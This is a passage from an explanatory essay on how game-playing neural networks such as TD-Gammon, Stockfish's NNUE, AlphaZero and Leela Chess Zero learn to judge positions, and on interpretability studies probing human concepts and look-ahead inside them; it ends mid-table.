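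In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester made a move that three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated another move higher, one that held a different defensive point. When it played out the positions after both moves, its move scored nearly a tenth of a point better on average. Experts concluded that holding that defensive point was generally more valuable than they had thought.

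Both lessons are rules that a beginner can memorise. People learned them by studying the program's choices and results, without having to understand its weights. Part of what the network had learned could therefore be put into words, though nobody had done so before. But each rule is a single correction, and a player who knows both still judges positions much less well than TD-Gammon.

### Stockfish changes its evaluation

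Chess allows a more direct comparison because one program, Stockfish, has used both kinds of evaluation. Stockfish is free, and volunteers have developed it for years. Experts wrote its old "classical" evaluation using chess concepts, and the developers tuned it by playing different versions against each other in huge numbers of test games. Few hand-written sets of rules for any skill have probably been tested as much.

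In August 2020 the developers added a neural network as an alternative. The design, called NNUE, came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, each input represents a king on one square and another piece on another, with 41,024 such inputs in each half of the network and about 10.5 million weights in the first layer. The designers chose these pairs, and training determined what each was worth and how they combined. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update the calculation without starting again.

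In the first results, reported in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish announced that version 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11.

The gap then grew to about 250 Elo points by the time the developers removed the classical evaluation, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. A player with that lead can expect to score about 81 per cent. An independent test, *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, measured a gap of about 295 points between Stockfish 16 with the network and with the classical evaluation. Stockfish is stronger with the network even though it typically examines only about half as many positions per second, so the network's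 judgements had to be good enough to make up for the lost speed.

The 250-point figure probably exaggerates the weakness of the written rules, because after version 12 the developers froze the classical evaluation but kept improving the network and the rest of the program around it. The early lead of about 90 points is a fairer comparison in this respect, since the classical evaluation was then still up to date. Even that lead is impressive, because the first networks were new and the rules had been tuned for years.

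Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation in the summer of 2023. Their note explaining the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, says that the evaluation took up roughly a quarter of the code and was "probably the best of its class". By then Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, Stockfish was about two Elo points weaker without it. Version 16.1, the first release without the classical evaluation, had a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide.

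Another of their reasons was that in five releases the old code had not supplied extra inputs for the network or ideas for the search, though they had kept it partly in that hope. In backgammon, by contrast, hand-made features had greatly improved TD-Gammon. Stockfish's network, which has millions of weights and was trained on millions of positions, may have already learned whatever the old terms could have added. This is a guess, because the developers did not report a systematic attempt to combine the old terms with the network. Even if it is right, it leaves open whether such networks represent human concepts internally, which researchers have studied in AlphaZero.

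Stockfish provides an unusually clear measurement for the second of the three tests, whether rules can replace a skill. The best set of rules people had written for judging chess positions filled about a quarter of a large program and played about 250 points worse than the network. A readable set of rules might still match the network, because the developers stopped improving their rules once they had it. They did not try to rewrite the rules by studying the network's judgements, as backgammon players had done on a small scale with TD-Gammon. Feigenbaum's expert systems failed in a similar way, and that failure too was limited to the rules people managed to write.

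The ratings also measure more than judgement, because Stockfish uses an explicit search called alpha-beta with either evaluation. Alpha-beta works through moves and replies, skips lines that cannot affect the choice, and evaluates the positions where it stops. The network was also trained on evaluations that a program had reached by searching to a moderate depth, so it learned to predict in a single pass some of what search would find. Stockfish then searches further using those predictions. Its rating therefore doesn't show how well such a network would play without search.

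## Chess without search: step-by-step calculation trained into a single pass

Researchers can test how well a network plays without search by switching the search off and letting the network choose every move. The networks that do best at this learned from search. Most of them follow the design of AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random weights and no knowledge except the rules.

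### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves both.

The network proposes moves by assigning them probabilities, and a search then examines them. The search goes through the tree of possible continuations 800 times, each time following promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average for every move along the path. The program then plays a move, favouring those the search visited most, and repeats the process until the game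 ends. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities shift towards the share of visits each move received, and its value estimates towards the result of the game. The improved network then guides the next searches.

The search has to divide its visits between moves that look good so far and moves it has hardly examined. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for a small program of this kind. On each trip, the search follows the move with the highest score:

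score = average value so far + bonus

bonus = 1.5 × network's probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

Suppose a player has three moves. Move A wins a pawn, and the network gives it a probability of 60 per cent. Most of the early visits go to A, until the search finds a strong reply for the opponent and A's average value falls. After 100 visits, the figures might be:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
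|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The next visit goes to B. Each visit to B reduces its bonus, so C soon gets a turn as well. By the end, A might have 160 visits, B 600 and C 40, which are shares of 20, 75 and 5 per cent. These shares become the target for the policy output, which had given 60, 30 and 10. The error for this position is:

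−(0.20 × ln 0.60 + 0.75 × ln 0.30 + 0.05 × ln 0.10) = 1.12

If the network's probabilities matched the shares exactly, the error would be 0.69, the lowest possible for this target. Gradient descent reduces the error by raising the probability of B and lowering that of A. One position changes the weights very little, but AlphaZero trained on 44 million games. After enough similar positions, the network gives moves like B a higher probability than moves like A before any search begins.

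The program could instead learn to predict only the move that the search chose. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared this method with learning each move's share of the search's visits, using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Both networks picked the search's move slightly more than half the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so preferring the wrong one adds little to the network's error. Training then has more effect on the positions where the choice matters.

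### Deliberation turned into intuition

Anthony and colleagues, who independently developed a similar training loop, compared the search to slow, deliberate thought and the network to intuition. A player who studies positions at length begins to see good moves sooner, and her better first impressions make her analysis more productive. In their Hex experiment, a network using one pass per move won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. That search had no network to guide it, but it simulated 10,000 games before every move.

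The comparison with human learning has limits. In the chess example, the search found the reply that refutes move A, but the network receives only the three percentages from it. The network has to learn to predict them from features of the position, which need not include that reply. A person who works out why a move fails usually remembers the reason, at least for a while, and can tell someone else.

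AlphaZero's search also differs from the explicit rules a beginner learns. Nearly every line of moves it explores ends with the network's intuitive estimate of the position, so the search depends on these estimates from the start. In the first games they are worthless, and the only reliable information comes from positions where the game is over. A beginner eventually stops using her rules, but AlphaZero still searches in competition.

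The resulting intuition is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that networks of the same design learned chess, Go and shogi, but a network trained on one of these games cannot play another well. A human chess player new to Go would at least know to consider what her opponent might do next.

### How well the networks play

Braun's program shows how much a small network depends on search. It has about 6.3 million weights and trained for two and a half days. Without search, its rating was about 1658 on a scale based on matches against Stockfish. With 100 visits per move, the rating rose by about 800 points to about 2456, and with 100,000 it rose by about another 800 to 3251.

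Larger networks need search less. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights on the results of Stockfish's search. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move in positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which the network learned to predict. The network then solved 95 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, positions in which the player has to find a winning sequence of moves. Memorization cannot explain this, because only about one in 75 of the puzzle positions was in the training data. The network runs once for every legal move, so it does not quite choose in a single pass, but it never examines the moves that could follow.

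In blitz games against people on Lichess, this network had a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299. They also gave it 2299 in a tournament between chess engines, but this isn't independent confirmation, because they set the tournament's scale using the network's Lichess rating against programs.

Ruoss and colleagues suggested three reasons for the gap. First, the network was bad at finishing games, and people often resign lost positions while programs play on. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100 per cent, so it could switch between a mate in three and a mate in five without completing either. When its best five moves all looked certain to win, the researchers had Stockfish check this and choose among them, so even this player had some help from search. Second, people and programs on Lichess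 play mostly among themselves, so the same rating may mean different things in the two groups. Third, the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes, and only the third clearly concerns the quality of the network's judgement. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, add that online ratings are well above those from in-person games, and that nobody has tested such networks in slow games. They prefer the term "master" to "grandmaster". The 2895 figure shows that the network beats strong players at fast online chess, but it is not directly comparable to a grandmaster's official rating.

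A newer network does better with much less computation. The largest playing network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has 191 million weights and learned from recorded games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Its policy output was trained to match the visit shares from those games. When it chooses each move in a single pass, it has a rating of 2374 ± 37, on a scale that fixes the older network at 2299, and uses about one fifty-sixth of the older network's computation per move. When it evaluates every legal move, as the older network does, its rating rises to 2466.

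Search still adds a great deal to networks of this strength. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, an earlier Leela network's Elo rating rose from 2292 to 2858 with 400 search visits per move. A player with that lead would be expected to score about 96 per cent of the points against the lower-rated player.

These results fit the evidence from human masters, which suggested that a player can judge well without calculating but will play better with calculation. A single pass can also take account of how one piece affects another. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives an example in which an earlier version of Chessformer plays Black. The network's first choice was a pawn move that trapped a white rook, to which it gave a probability of 37 per cent. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that blocked the rook's escape, that probability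 fell below 5 per cent. The network's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 40 to 17 per cent, although White now had one pawn fewer. A formula with a fixed value for each pawn would have rated Black's position higher after the change. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position to show the network at its best, and a person who sees it can explain in a sentence why the estimates changed.

### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

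Chessformer learned to imitate a player that searches, but then had to play without searching. Miłosz and colleagues saw two problems with this. The share of search visits a move receives only roughly indicates how well the move will work for a player that cannot search. The training positions also came from games between players that searched, and a network playing without search will reach different ones. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Chessformer, training the finished network further on games it played against itself without search.

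For each move in these games, the program compared the network's estimates of the position before and after it. Training made the move more likely if the estimate had improved and less likely if it had worsened. In the main version, Miłosz and colleagues also penalised the network for giving up moves that the original network had rated as promising. Without any such restraint, the network lost almost all variety. From the starting position, it gave 99.9 per cent of its probability to a single sequence of four moves, two by each side, whereas the original had spread 95 per cent over about 22,000 sequences.

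Another version rewarded the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, good or bad. A third learned the solutions to puzzles instead of playing games. Each version trained for 2,000 steps, and the tests used 100,000 puzzles from Lichess and a separate set of 20,000 hard ones.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
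| Self-play, keeping promising moves | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play, spreading over all moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Puzzles only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The rating changes have margins of error of eight or nine points. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version only once and tried many settings, so the main version's 12-point gain is best read as no loss of strength.

Fine-tuning on self-play mostly corrected errors where the original network already rated the right move fairly highly. In 71 per cent of the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. Fine-tuning never corrected an error where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5 per cent.

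The version trained only on puzzles improved by almost three percentage points on test puzzles that were not in its training data. But it became much worse at chess as a whole, losing 730 of 1,000 games against the original network and winning 169.

One likely reason is that a puzzle always has a winning move, while most positions in a game do not. A network that trains only on puzzles may come to favour sacrifices and checks in quiet positions, where they lose. Miłosz and colleagues similarly blame the mismatch between puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games, though they did not report what kinds of mistake lost it the games. If this is right, tactical skill helps only when combined with a sense of when a tactic is likely to work, and training the skill can damage that sense. Braun had a milder version of the same problem while building his program, when several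 changes improved the measurements for one stage of training without improving the program overall.

Ordinary forgetting could also explain the loss. All of a network's skills depend on the same weights. If further training includes only one kind of example, the error doesn't penalize changes that harm performance on other kinds. The network may have lost strength because it saw no ordinary positions for 2,000 steps, and training it only on endgames might have been just as harmful. If so, the result is evidence about the effects of narrow training and shows very little about how the parts of chess skill depend on one another.

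The experiment cannot rule out forgetting as the explanation for the loss of strength. The puzzle version trained on different positions from the others, and it learned by copying correct answers instead of from its own games. Self-play preserved the network's strength even without any restraint, so the penalty for giving up promising moves was not necessary. Playing whole games may have been enough, as the forgetting explanation would predict. A better test would mix ordinary positions into the puzzle training. If the network then kept both its strength and its gains on puzzles, forgetting would be enough to explain the loss. Miłosz and colleagues did not report such a test.

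However, forgetting cannot explain every gap between puzzle skill and playing strength, because such gaps also appear in networks that nobody fine-tuned. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, their smallest network and the earlier Leela network, both playing without search, each solved about 89 per cent of the puzzles. Yet Leela's rating was 267 points higher, a gap as large as the one that puzzle training produced. The comparison does not show what caused this gap, because the networks differed in other ways, including that Leela's received the previous moves as input.

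These results don't show whether the network has separable parts. Even if one part detected tactics and another evaluated quiet positions, both would affect the same move probabilities, so training on puzzles could weaken the second part even if the two remained separate. A single pass may also contain steps, even without an external search. Answering either question requires looking inside the network, where *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found signs of look-ahead that later layers sometimes override.

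## AlphaZero: how far human chess concepts account for its judgement

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so its network could not have picked up human concepts by copying human players. A network trained on human games might represent king safety just because the players it imitated worried about it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021, revised 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for the concepts that chess players use.

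The researchers examined AlphaZero's network without search and followed it through a million steps of training. The network has 20 main layers, each producing 16,384 numbers.

### Reading human concepts from the network

Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, which still used hand-written evaluation. It calculates a total score and separate scores for material, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, space, passed pawns (which no enemy pawn can stop) and imbalance (an adjustment for particular combinations of pieces). McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts, which were more specific, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen or whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. A program could calculate every concept from the position, so people had already put all of them into rules.

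Each probe tried to predict one concept from the activity of one layer, using a weighted sum. To fit the weights, the researchers minimised:

average squared error + λ × (sum of the weights' sizes)

The second part is a penalty of strength λ that pushes most of the weights to zero. This keeps the probe simple, or *sparse*, because it has to rely on a small part of the layer's activity. The researchers fitted probes for every layer at many points in AlphaZero's training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to fit the probes and tested them on others.

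For concepts with a numerical value, they scored the probes as follows:

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error ÷ squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The researchers also fitted probes to the board position itself and to an untrained network, to check that training had made the concept easier to read.

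Probes could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network. After 64,000 training steps, the probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Probes also predicted quite accurately whether a player could capture the queen or faced mate in one. Accuracy on mate threats kept rising through the later layers, which suggests that a single pass through the network takes some account of the opponent's next move.

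Other concepts were hard or impossible to read from the network's activity. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop's, which is the first thing a hand-written formula needs to correct a bishop's value. Many of the other failures also concerned pawns. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them may be spread across more of the activity than a sparse probe can use. The failures therefore do not show that the network fails to use this information.

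Some units in the first layer respond to small groups of neighbouring pieces, much as Chase and Simon's account of human masters would predict. But the network's design makes this almost inevitable, because the first calculation combines each square only with the squares next to it.

### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts

The figure of 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's activity predicts a score that people designed. It does not mean that human concepts account for three quarters of AlphaZero's judgement. AlphaZero also may not use the information that the probe finds, a limitation of all probes.

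McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, predicting the network's value output from human concepts:

predicted value = tanh(weight 1 × concept 1 + weight 2 × concept 2 + … + constant)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to +1, the range of AlphaZero's value output. The rest of the formula is the kind programmers used to write by hand, except that its weights are chosen to imitate AlphaZero.

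The researchers first fitted a formula to AlphaZero's evaluation using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the piece values players commonly use. The researchers then used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They describe how the six weights changed during training, but give no overall figure for how closely the formula matched the network. The experiment therefore shows which of these concepts were associated with AlphaZero's evaluation at each stage, but not how much of the evaluation they explain together.

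### The order in which the concepts appeared

In the revised version, which averages over three training runs, material and space were the first concepts whose weights clearly differed from zero, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights did not grow substantially until about 32,000. Many concepts also became much easier to read from the network around then. Imbalance hardly mattered at any stage. The timing for space is uncertain, because the 2021 version reported that it emerged late.

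Kramnik came to a similar view before seeing the other results, by looking at games between copies of the network saved at different stages of training. He thought that the copy from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. The copy from 32,000 steps valued material soundly and won all 100 games against it. The copy from 64,000 steps was better at evaluating king safety, so it could give up material for an attack that its opponent underestimated. By 128,000 steps, the network could often identify which of these attacks would fail, and it would then accept the sacrificed material, defend, and win.

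People also learn the value of the pieces first, but usually because a teacher tells them. AlphaZero had no teacher, so the order must come partly from the game. One likely reason is that an extra queen helps in almost any position, while an exposed king matters only if the opponent can attack it. TD-Gammon also learned simple values before it learned how they depended on the rest of the board. Chess seems to work this way to some extent, although Tesauro had doubted that it would.

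Kramnik also thought that the network learned tactics before longer-term strategy. McGrath and colleagues tested this with 1,000 games from openings that lead to sharp tactical play and 1,000 from quieter openings. The copy of the network from 64,000 training steps was stronger than the copy from 32,000 by 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quieter ones. The next doubling of training added 152 and 123 points. The differences are in the direction Kramnik expected but small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

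AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently from human openings. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players came to use a wider range of first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero was at first about equally likely to play any of the 20 possible first moves, and then narrowed its choice. The comparison is slightly unfair because the historical games come from many generations of fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include games it played as a beginner.

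Separate training runs also produced networks that favoured different moves. Players today consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening about equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of around 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. A network can therefore strongly favour one move even when there is probably no good reason to, and in such cases there may be no chess principle for researchers to find.

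### What the human concepts leave out

If a formula built from human concepts fails to match AlphaZero's evaluation, the network may be using concepts that are not in the formula. But known concepts can also leave a remainder when they affect each other. Suppose that an exposed king costs a player one pawn while the queens are on the board, and nothing once they are gone. If the four possible cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of the two factors gives these values:

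| King | Queens | Correct value | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | On the board | −1 | −0.75 |
| Exposed | Gone | 0 | −0.25 |
| Safe | On the board | 0 | −0.25 |
| Safe | Gone | 0 | +0.25 |

The sum is wrong by a quarter of a pawn every time and accounts for only two thirds of the variation (r² = 0.67), although it includes both relevant concepts and the whole rule can be stated in one sentence. The formula that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero had no terms for pairs of concepts, though some of Stockfish's scores already combine several factors.

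A probe can also miss information that is present in the network's layers. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks the square where it can capture a queen. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often, and miss captures elsewhere. The human definition of a concept may also be partly a matter of opinion. Stockfish's score for threats depends on how much its programmers thought each threat was worth, so a network could detect all the same threats and still weigh them differently.

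The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to account for the capture. These errors therefore reflect a familiar chess idea that Stockfish handles in its search.

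Much of the rest of AlphaZero's computation is still unexplained. For most of the concepts that probes could detect, accuracy stopped improving by about the tenth layer, so the later layers must be doing something else, such as choosing moves or calculating quantities the probes did not test for. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using human concepts. They could interpret some, including one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

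### Searching for concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; revised version published 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched these later layers for concepts that people might not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that helps to explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another.

They began with 3,974 positions in which the final network and a slightly weaker, earlier copy preferred different moves. Whatever made the difference in these positions was something AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied this condition:

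v · (activity in the preferred line after t moves) ≥ v · (activity in the rejected line after t moves)

The dot means multiplying each number in the activity by the matching number in v and adding up the results. The condition had to hold at every step t, so whatever v measured was always at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the condition, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which again left most of those numbers at zero.

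To check the method, the researchers first used it to find directions for themes that players already know, such as open files and good squares for knights. Steering the network along one of these directions could make it solve more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence that the network uses such concepts in choosing its moves than a successful probe would be.

The researchers then kept only the unknown directions that another network could learn. For each direction, they collected positions in which it separated the preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They trained another copy on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games to see how much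 any good examples would have helped. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

A second filter kept a direction only if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions. The filter is a rough test of whether an idea is new, since a player may understand an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

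### Four grandmasters study the examples

The grandmasters who tried to learn the remaining concepts were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each had two hours to choose moves in a first set of positions, with about four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then spent an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and two hours on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reason for it. The published scores do not identify the players:

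| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The improvement is encouraging, but it does not establish that the players learned the particular concepts. The study had no control group that attempted both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The researchers assigned positions to the two sets at random, but the second set may still have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have simply learned to look for more surprising moves, though the researchers thought this less likely because such experienced players look for surprising moves anyway. A better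 test would have included new positions from concepts that the player had not studied. If scores had risen just as much on those, the players would have learned something more general. The experiment with student networks included such a comparison.

### Learning a concept without a rule

Nobody gave the grandmasters a name for any concept or a rule for applying it. The method produces a direction and a set of example positions, but no description in words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals. They warned that this description might be incomplete, and a player could hardly use it to choose a move.

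Two of the examples show why. In one, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still stand better. In the other, White improved the queen's position and prepared to advance a pawn in front of White's own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four examples of the concept, but found two of the next four.

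After seeing the second example, the player could explain that the queen move stopped a knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared the later advance. But it is hard to say what the two positions have in common, and so when the same idea will work again. Feigenbaum had the same difficulty with his experts.

Someone could still find a rule that captures the concept. Backgammon players needed several years to turn some of TD-Gammon's preferences into advice that a beginner could use, and these grandmasters had five hours. Schut and colleagues did not test whether players would have learned as much from a written explanation. They also gave their examples to four of the strongest players in the world, who, like Polanyi's intelligent pupil, could supply most of what the teaching left out.

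## Inside Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead, habits and overruled solutions

A network that chooses its move in a single pass could still look ahead within that pass, because its layers run one after another. An early layer might compute where a line of play leads, and a later layer might use the result. Or the network might have learned to associate certain arrangements of pieces with certain moves, without computing anything about the moves that follow. The two kinds of network could play identical chess. Most researchers who have tried to tell them apart have studied Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off.

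Recent Leela networks are transformers, the design that language models also use. The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists in two stages. In the first, called attention, each square takes in information from the others, and a weight for each pair of squares sets how much passes between them. The second stage processes each square's list on its own. The final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This helps researchers find information about a move, since it is likely to be in the lists for the squares involved.

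### Information about later moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found the first signs that Leela's network calculates ahead. They used puzzles in which one player has a single winning line at least three moves long, counting each player's turn as a move. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and a white rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for those. Of the rest, they kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved.

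Their first test was patching. For each puzzle, they looked for a small change to the board, such as an added or missing piece, that had a large effect on the main network's choice but hardly any on the weaker network's. They then copied the activity of one square, in one layer, from the changed position into a run on the original. They measured the damage in log odds:

log odds = ln(probability of the right move ÷ (1 − probability of the right move))

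In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most, because nothing else differed yet. In the last layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most. In between, the square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, became important. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. The choice of the first move therefore depended on information at a square that the player's pieces would not reach until a later turn.

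Jenner and colleagues next looked for the route this information takes. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which are separate sets of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the single weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18. Setting all the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

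The weights of other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its landing square, so the network could not use what the piece would attack from there. In puzzles with more than three moves, blocking them lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activity, given where the first move lands. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The other two tests show that the network also uses this information.

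Together, the three results are good evidence that the network computes something about the third move and uses it in choosing the first, but they do not show what procedure it follows. The selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that has just moved there. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

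### Different mechanisms for different positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines of play in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a clear effect in many puzzles. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe predicted its landing square only poorly, though still better than in a network with random weights.

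The effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head that Jenner and colleagues found in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the player then moves to a different square. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no head had a strong effect. The layer 12 head also had a stronger effect in lines that end in checkmate than in lines that do not, while the opposite was true of another head in the same layer.

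An ordinary search program follows every line by the same procedure. The mechanisms Cruz found look more like a collection of specialised routines. But they are somewhat general, since the layer 12 head seems to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later. Cruz could not tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap, because a learned pattern about what follows a capture is a small piece of look-ahead.

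Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two lines. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. This shows that later moves matter in both lines. It could also mean that the network compares lines, as a search does, but the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so lowering the probability of one of the two moves will raise the other's even if the network makes no comparison.

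### Reading out a move at every layer

If the network calculates in steps, its preferred move might change from layer to layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first released in 2025 and since revised, Elias Sandmann and colleagues read out that move at each layer. They took the activity after a chosen layer, set everything that later layers would add to zero, and used the network's policy output to turn the result into move probabilities. This works because each layer adds to the existing activity instead of replacing it. They kept the rescaling that Leela's network applies to the activity after every stage.

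The method has an advantage here because it requires no further training. Other researchers train a separate readout for each layer to predict the network's final answer, but this tends to hide any disagreement between the network's middle and final layers.

Sandmann and colleagues treated each readout as a separate player and ran a tournament. The readout from the input, before any information had passed between squares, had an Elo rating of 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5 (the 15 layers are numbered from 0 to 14), then hardly improved for several layers, reaching 1117 after layer 11. The last three layers added more than 1,100 points, raising the rating to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the end.

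The middle layers may contribute more than their low ratings suggest, by computing information that the policy output cannot yet use. The patching results suggest an example. In layers 10 and 11, information about the third move is on that move's landing square, where it cannot directly affect the first move's score. It reaches the first move's square around layer 12, where the ratings also start to rise quickly.

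In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by sacrificing a knight. The readout from the input favoured queen moves, and those from the first few layers favoured captures. After layer 9, the most likely move was a queen check that loses the queen, at 49 per cent. After layer 12, it was a rook move, at 52 per cent. The knight sacrifice was briefly the most likely move in the middle layers and finished at 88 per cent. The order of the moves kept changing across the layers, rather than one move becoming steadily more likely.

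### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Sometimes the network changes from the right move to a wrong one. In another puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two with Qxf1+, a queen capture on f1 that gives check. The table shows the probabilities of this move and of Qc8, a retreat to Black's back row, along with each readout's rating in whole games.

| Readout | Elo rating | Qxf1+ (wins) | Qc8 (retreats) |
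|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 11 | 1117 | 60.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| After layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
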